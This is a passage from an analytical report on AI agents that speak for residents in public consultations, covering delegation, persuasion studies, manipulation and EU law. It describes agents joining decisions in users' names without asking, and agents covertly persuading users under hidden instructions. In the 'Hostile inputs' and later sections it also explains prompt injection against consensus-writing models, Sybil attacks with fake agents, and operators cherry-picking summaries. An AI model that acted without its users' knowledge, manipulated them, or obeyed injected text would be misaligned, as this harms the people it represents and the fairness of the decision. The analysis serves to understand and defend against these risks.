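Asking what would be best for voters therefore mostly changed the votes of people who disagreed with the model. The method looked much better on subjects where experts largely agree. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own positions matched the experts' on all of those subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether the models reasoned well about each voter or voted for what they already favoured.

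The voters were fictional and the models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of what real Republicans would want on reflection. They do show why a claim about someone's informed preferences needs checking with that person. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for AI that promotes human flourishing, but leaves open when a system may resist what users say they want and who has the standing to define flourishing.

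The defence justifies informing people before they choose, but not overriding their choice. The soft paternalist stops the man at the bridge because nobody can tell him about the damage in a language he understands. An agent can tell the resident about the research on turbines and illness, then ask her to allocate her points again. If she still gives the large sites nothing, the agent should accept that as her answer.

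### Joining in without asking

An agent can also take part in a decision that its user knows nothing about, as agents on Habermolt do. Suppose Sanne's agent joins a discussion about a solar field and supports the plan in her name while she is at work.

If the agent's designers arranged this because they think being heard is good for Sanne, the act can be paternalistic. If they did it to make their discussions look busy, they are just using her name. Either way, she loses the option of staying out. People sometimes avoid a consultation because they don't trust it or because they think others know more, and an agent that takes part for them makes their silence count as support.

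The obvious defence is that Sanne consented when she signed up and chose how often her agent would look for discussions. Her consent covers subjects she could have expected at the time, but the defence is weaker for a subject that hadn't occurred to her. It isn't available at all if a municipality creates agents for all residents and lets them opt out, because those residents never agreed to have one.

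A better defence compares the agent with an elected representative, who also votes on many things without asking anyone, though a representative's votes get more scrutiny. Burke insisted on voting by his own judgement, but he had to answer to Bristol for his votes. Members of parliament vote in public under their own names, journalists and rivals look for their mistakes, and thousands of people have an interest in each vote. Only Sanne has much interest in what her agent did, and no rival agent gains anything by telling her about it.

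In one respect she has more control than a voter, because she can question or dismiss her agent without waiting for an election. But she has to notice a problem first, and a replacement built on the same model may behave the same way. The comparison therefore supports agents that tell their users about each decision before it is final, but not agents that take part without their users noticing.

### Advice, a draft or a vote

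How much authority should people hand over? Much depends on what happens if they do nothing:

| What the person hands over | What the agent does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains the options and may suggest one | No vote |
| A draft | Fills in the points and reasons for approval | No vote |
| A revocable vote | Votes, then tells the person, who can cancel | The vote counts |
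| A standing vote | Votes without telling the person each time | This vote counts, and so do later ones |

A right to cancel or correct a vote protects people only if they use it, and few of Habermolt's users have ever revised an opinion. Suppose 1,000 people have agents, the agents misstate 100 of their votes, and 9% of people check. About 9 errors are corrected and 91 stand. If the agents had instead prepared drafts for approval, those 91 errors would have disappeared, but only the 90 or so people who check would have voted. Organisers have to choose between many votes, some of them wrong, and a few votes that people have checked.

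*Position* (2026) argues for language models that serve people's long-term well-being. It answers the charge of paternalism by proposing that users would choose how much the model may push back, see its reasons, and be able to overrule it. The paper concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. Someone still decides which options users get, and people who never change a setting get the designer's default.

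People may also delegate more than is good for the group. Under *liquid democracy*, voters can pass their vote to someone they trust and take it back later. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes two experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have if everyone had voted. The paper also warns that one capable AI agent could collect votes from many people. The experiments did not use AI representatives, but people could be even more tempted to delegate to an agent that seems knowledgeable and is free.

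A draft seems the best default for a public decision like the Frisian one. Residents save most of the effort, and their views count only once they have approved them. Advice is better when the council mainly wants people's reasons, because a draft may give reasons that aren't theirs. A revocable vote suits frequent, minor decisions in which people would otherwise have no voice, such as most votes cast by investment funds. Even then, the permission should name the subjects it covers and expire unless the person renews it. The agent should report each vote early enough for the person to cancel it, and abstain when something new comes up.

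### The cost of refusing delegation

These limits can also exclude people. A nurse who works nights and looks after two children may never open a consultation website, and requiring her to approve every draft could keep her from being heard just as much as banning agents would. Demos' *Work in Progress* (2026), by Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer, lists political disengagement and falling participation among the signs that democracies are failing to listen. Agents could bring some people back. When Anthis and colleagues asked about the benefits, participants were most excited about being represented in technical discussions, followed by having their case argued better and contributing to more policies than they could alone.

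Refusing to let people delegate a choice can also be paternalistic. Sunstein's *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (2017) argues that people often don't want to choose, and that an institution that makes them choose overrides that wish. By Dworkin's definition, a council acts paternalistically if it bans agents because taking part is good for residents, but not if it bans agents because misread votes would distort the result for everybody, since it is then protecting other people.

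The nurse's complaint is therefore a good argument against banning delegation completely, but a weaker one against putting conditions on it. The people with the least time to take part also have the least time to check an agent, so uncorrected errors would probably be most common among the people delegation is supposed to help. A draft she could check on her phone in two minutes would serve her better than a vote she never sees. The council could also pay people for their time or ask fewer questions.

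The other worry about delegation is that people will lose the habit of thinking about public questions. Gudiño-Rosero expects this "political deskilling" to happen if agents work well, because citizens who are confident that their agents vote as they would may care less about understanding what they are voting for. They would then be worse at noticing an agent's mistakes, so the right to correct it would protect them less over time. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, has a related concern that AI could make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent while eroding the deliberation behind them. Altman would prefer to use AI to support deliberation.

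Nobody has yet followed users of AI representatives for long enough to measure any loss of skill. The risk is greater for people who already attend meetings and write to the council. People who never took part have little practice to lose, and some may learn from an agent that explains its choices. The possible loss of skill also gives the council a non-paternalistic reason to limit the use of agents, because everyone depends on having enough citizens who can tell when an official or an agent is wrong.

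Gudiño-Rosero recommends that citizens keep control of the model, code and data behind any agent that represents them personally. If such agents prove too hard to govern, the alternative is to model elected politicians from public records and use the results mainly to support decisions. A municipality could take a smaller step by having the agent ask residents to write a sentence of their own before it shows a draft, and occasionally leave a decision entirely to them. This would take the nurse a little more time, so she should be able to skip it.

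## How can the result be manipulated?

The designers of a paternalistic agent at least want to benefit residents. Someone who only wants the turbines built could use the same agent to change what residents think or what the council hears from them.

*Persuasion* gives people reasons that they can examine and reject. *Manipulation* bypasses their judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that online influence is manipulative when it is hidden. This suggests testing whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. If a resident learned that a developer had paid for her agent to mention only the arguments for a wind park, she would probably discount them. The test isn't perfect, since some defaults work just as well after they are disclosed.

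People can also manipulate a result without changing anyone's mind, by inventing participants or leaving out an option. Here the test is whether participants would still accept the result if they knew how it came about. (Voting theorists also use the word for voters who misreport their own preferences, but those voters have only their own votes to misuse.)

Manipulation can come from the agent, from participants or outsiders, or from the *operator*. The operator is whoever runs the process, such as a municipality or a company it hires.

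### Agents that change their users' minds

Language models are now better at written persuasion than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unpolitical, and how much further the AI moved it:

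| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

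The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who were told more false claims were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had lied. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, chatbots' arguments also tended to become less accurate as they packed in more claims. An agent that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes is openly giving reasons, but nobody can examine that many. This kind of persuasion is therefore close to manipulation, especially if the operator doesn't care whether the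 claims are true.

In these experiments, every conversation with a persuader was about the policy. A chatbot that people use for other things has fewer chances to persuade them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

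The one open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a finer scale did show a small effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news to create openings. But people whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more often without being more persuaded, so a passing mention may be a weak argument. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

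This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but much less reassuring about an agent that interviews residents before speaking for them, because the interview covers the very subject the council will decide. In a side experiment closer to this case, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and gave some of them a version instructed to present social media favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, almost half the effect of the open conversation about basic income (0.36). Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.10.

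If one model interviews every resident, any slant it has pushes them all in the same direction, whereas persuaders on opposite sides of a campaign partly cancel each other out. If 46% favour a wind park and the interviews add five points, the council would record a 51% majority. Most of the effect would probably fade, but the council would already have counted the votes by then. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months.

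An interviewing agent should therefore ask short questions and make few claims of its own. The council could also give a random half of participants an ordinary form instead and compare the two groups' answers. This would reveal only a large slant. If the Frisian consultation had split its 1,376 participants this way, a five-point difference could easily have been due to chance. Testing the agent directly is more sensitive, because a slant has to appear in what it writes. An auditor can send it the same opening messages hundreds of times and check which arguments it brings up.

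### Hostile inputs

An AI mediator has to read whatever participants write, so a participant can write instructions to the model instead of an opinion, an attack known as *prompt injection*. In a thesis on digital twins, Gudiño-Rosero tested this attack on seven small language models that write consensus statements, not on twins of individual people.

The test used 62 questions from the Habermas Machine's British discussions. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group of about five with a hostile text and checked whether the model's statement changed sides. The results include only cases in which the model had reported the majority position correctly before the attack. When the hostile text was meant to produce a yes, 58% of the "no" statements and 79% of the undecided ones changed to yes. A single honest dissenter could hardly have such an effect. The attack works because the model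 doesn't reliably distinguish opinions it should summarise from instructions it should follow.

Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable to the attacks, and a small push matters most in such groups. With nearly every model, the attacks worked better for positions held by right-wing unionist parties than for those held by left-wing parties that favour independence for parts of the UK.

Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to one of the models: a second model to screen out suspicious texts, a program to reduce each opinion to a position and a few reasons, and training to make the original model count the positions before writing. The defences cut the share of statements that an attack changed from 57.9% to 20.2%, but they also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. If all of those changes were errors, the defences would do more harm than good unless attackers targeted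 more than about 28% of discussions.

These were small models facing simple attacks, so we can infer little from the percentages about a large model or a skilled attacker. A council also has an easier defence: showing people the text. Participants in the Habermas Machine's trials ranked the statements themselves and would probably have rejected one that took the wrong side. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends that a random group of participants review a draft first, and that everyone then vote on it with a minimum turnout. Where agents read and rank one another's texts, as on Habermolt, a hostile text may affect the result before any person reads it.

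### Fake participants

An attacker who can't influence the model can try to outnumber the participants. In a *Sybil attack*, one person takes part under many identities. If a share s of n real participants supports a proposal, and f fake ones all support it too, the proposal gets a majority when

f > n(1 − 2s)

With 1,000 real participants and 45% support, 101 fakes are enough. With 30% support, it takes 401.

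The number of fake participants needed to change the result depends on how many people take part, not on how many live in the municipality, so low turnout makes the attack easier. In the Frisian consultation, 114 fake participants who gave all their points to "residents do it themselves" would have moved it ahead of "the municipality takes the lead". Putting the least popular option, supplying the rest of the country with energy, in first place would have taken 366. If all of the roughly 76,000 eligible residents had taken part and divided their points as the actual participants did, the first attack would have needed about 6,300 fake participants.

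Other ways of combining views can be easier to attack. At the "egalitarian" setting, p = ∞, one fake participant with extreme values can move the result. On Polis, fake participants who vote alike might form their own opinion group. If 90% of each of two real groups support a statement, its consensus score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a third group made up of fakes rejects the statement almost unanimously, the score drops to nearly zero, which gives the fakes a veto however small their group is.

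AI makes it easier to invent hundreds of people who each give plausible reasons. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents can now coordinate on their own, join communities and fabricate a consensus. Vică, Uszkai and colleagues (2026), in *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, call this fabricated consensus a "synthetic majority". Real participants may then go along with what most of their neighbours seem to want.

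AI representatives make fake participants harder to spot. Organisers often try to detect them by looking for many similar texts, but real users' agents also produce similar texts, as they did on Habermolt. A filter for near-duplicates could remove genuine users and miss an attacker who told each fake agent to write differently. Organisers therefore have to check who is behind each agent instead of relying on its text.

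### What the operator decides

The operator doesn't need fake participants, because it can change the result through the list of options. Suppose 100 residents are choosing between a wind park and a solar field, which either the village or the municipality could own:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Wind park | Municipal solar | Village solar |
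| 35 | Village solar | Municipal solar | Wind park |
| 25 | Municipal solar | Village solar | Wind park |

Their agents report these preferences accurately. The winner still depends on what the operator puts on the list:

| Options on the list | Winner by first choices | Winner by the Schulze method |
|---|---|---|
| Wind park, solar | Solar, 60–40 | Solar |
| Wind park, village solar, municipal solar | Wind park, 40–35–25 | Municipal solar |
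| Wind park, village solar | Village solar, 60–40 | Village solar |
| Wind park, municipal solar | Municipal solar, 60–40 | Municipal solar |

If the operator counts only first choices, it can make any of the three plans win. Splitting solar into two options divides its supporters, so the wind park wins even though 60 residents like it least. The Schulze method prevents this, because municipal solar beats each of the other plans in a direct comparison. But no voting method can choose an option that isn't on the list, so an operator that prefers village solar can still leave out municipal solar.

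Splitting one option into several could have changed which option came first in the Frisian results. "The municipality takes the lead" received 31.59 points. If the list had split it into advice, supervision and compulsion, and its points had divided evenly, each would have had about 10.5, and "Residents do it themselves" would have come first with 23.36. Nobody suggests that the organisers chose the options to influence the result, but an operator who did so could defend either list as reasonable.

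Language models also give the operator choices that are harder to see. The operator writes the *prompts*, the model's instructions for interviewing people or summarising their views. It can also generate a summary repeatedly and publish the version it prefers. If each summary has a one-in-five chance of playing down the objections to a wind park, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one that does.

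The choice of model can also affect the result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. An operator could give a more persuasive model to the agents on one side, or use one to interview people whose minds the operator wants to change.

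People may spot interference when it is clearly off topic. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed. But a few extra arguments for wind turbines would look normal in a consultation about wind turbines.

### Safeguards and their cost in privacy

The safeguards that organisers could use each address a different source of manipulation, and several require them to collect or share more personal data:

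| Safeguard | Mainly protects against | Main gap | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verified person per agent | Outsiders with fake participants | Bribed or coerced participants | High if the operator can link names to opinions |
| Equal speaking budgets | Participants whose agents dominate by talking more | Fakes, which each get a budget too | Almost none |
| Published prompts and aggregation rules | The operator | Slants in the model's training | Almost none |
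| Independent reruns with other models | The operator's choice of model | Errors that all the models share | High if other companies receive residents' texts |
| Logs that users can inspect | The agent and the operator | Users who never look | A lasting record of political views |

Verifying identity matters most where anyone can sign up, because the other safeguards work only if the participants are real. It intrudes less on privacy if two organisations share the work. One checks each resident's identity and issues a single anonymous code, and the other collects opinions and sees only the codes. This protects privacy only if the two don't combine their records. Small villages need extra care because the opinions themselves may identify people.

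Even a perfect identity check doesn't show who is instructing the agent. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) points out that a digital credential is only as secure as its owner's control of the secret key. Anyone who hands over the key has in effect given the credential away. A company that holds the keys of 10,000 users' agents could therefore cast 10,000 verified votes. Having users keep their keys and approve each vote themselves would be safer.

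An agent's logs can also make it easier to buy or coerce votes. Sanne needs to see what her agent wrote and how it voted so she can correct it, but she could also show that record to a landlord who offers her money or threatens her. Elections avoid this with secret ballots, which leave voters with no proof of how they voted. A consultation can let Sanne inspect her agent's reasoning and privately change her final vote until voting closes. The landlord then can't know whether the record still matches her vote.

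*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argues that participants should know the criteria a system uses to flag their texts and be able to appeal. Gudiño-Rosero warns, however, that attackers will study any published detector and learn to avoid it. The operator could publish the criteria and every prompt that shapes the result, but show the detector's technical details only to an independent auditor. Altman also calls for independent audits in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*.

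As with the choice of p, the operator should fix the models and the number of reruns in advance and publish all the results. Models that give the same winner may still share a bias. If they give different winners, the council should treat the result as undecided and go back to the residents. To protect residents' privacy, the operator can run downloadable models on its own computers, with an auditor present, instead of sending the texts to other companies.

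None of this prevents the operator from choosing a slanted list of options. The best protection against that is to let residents draft the list, as in Súdwest-Fryslân, and to let participants add options that enough of them support. This requires no extra personal data, but it takes time.

### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An interviewing agent with hidden instructions to promote a wind park might meet the first two conditions, but it is unclear whether a skewed consultation counts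 as significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, complains in *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines on the ban lack concrete examples about elections.

Second, the Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, assess the risks before putting the systems on the market. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027.

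The Commission has published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the draft's high-risk category would include chatbots that campaign for a candidate or policy, and voting advice tools that match a person's views to a party. It would exclude chatbots that give only neutral information and tools that count ballots.

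These rules leave large gaps for AI agents in collective decisions. A consultation like the Frisian one is neither an election nor a referendum, so an agent could try to persuade every resident without being high-risk under this provision. In a referendum, an agent that asks about a resident's values and suggests a vote would probably be high-risk, because it works much like a voting advice tool. A program that combines the votes would probably be exempt if voters never see its output, even though the rule it uses to combine them can decide the result.

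Data protection law covers consultations as well. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. An agent's estimate of a resident's values may therefore be protected even if she never stated her politics. Her consent to a consultation about turbines wouldn't allow the operator to use that estimate to predict her vote in an election. Residents who didn't take part haven't consented at all, so a council would struggle to justify modelling them as named individuals.

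These limits make it harder to check agents for bias. To find out whether its agents misrepresent conservatives more often than liberals, a council has to know which residents are conservative. The 2026 amendment gives more organisations a legal basis for using such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner.
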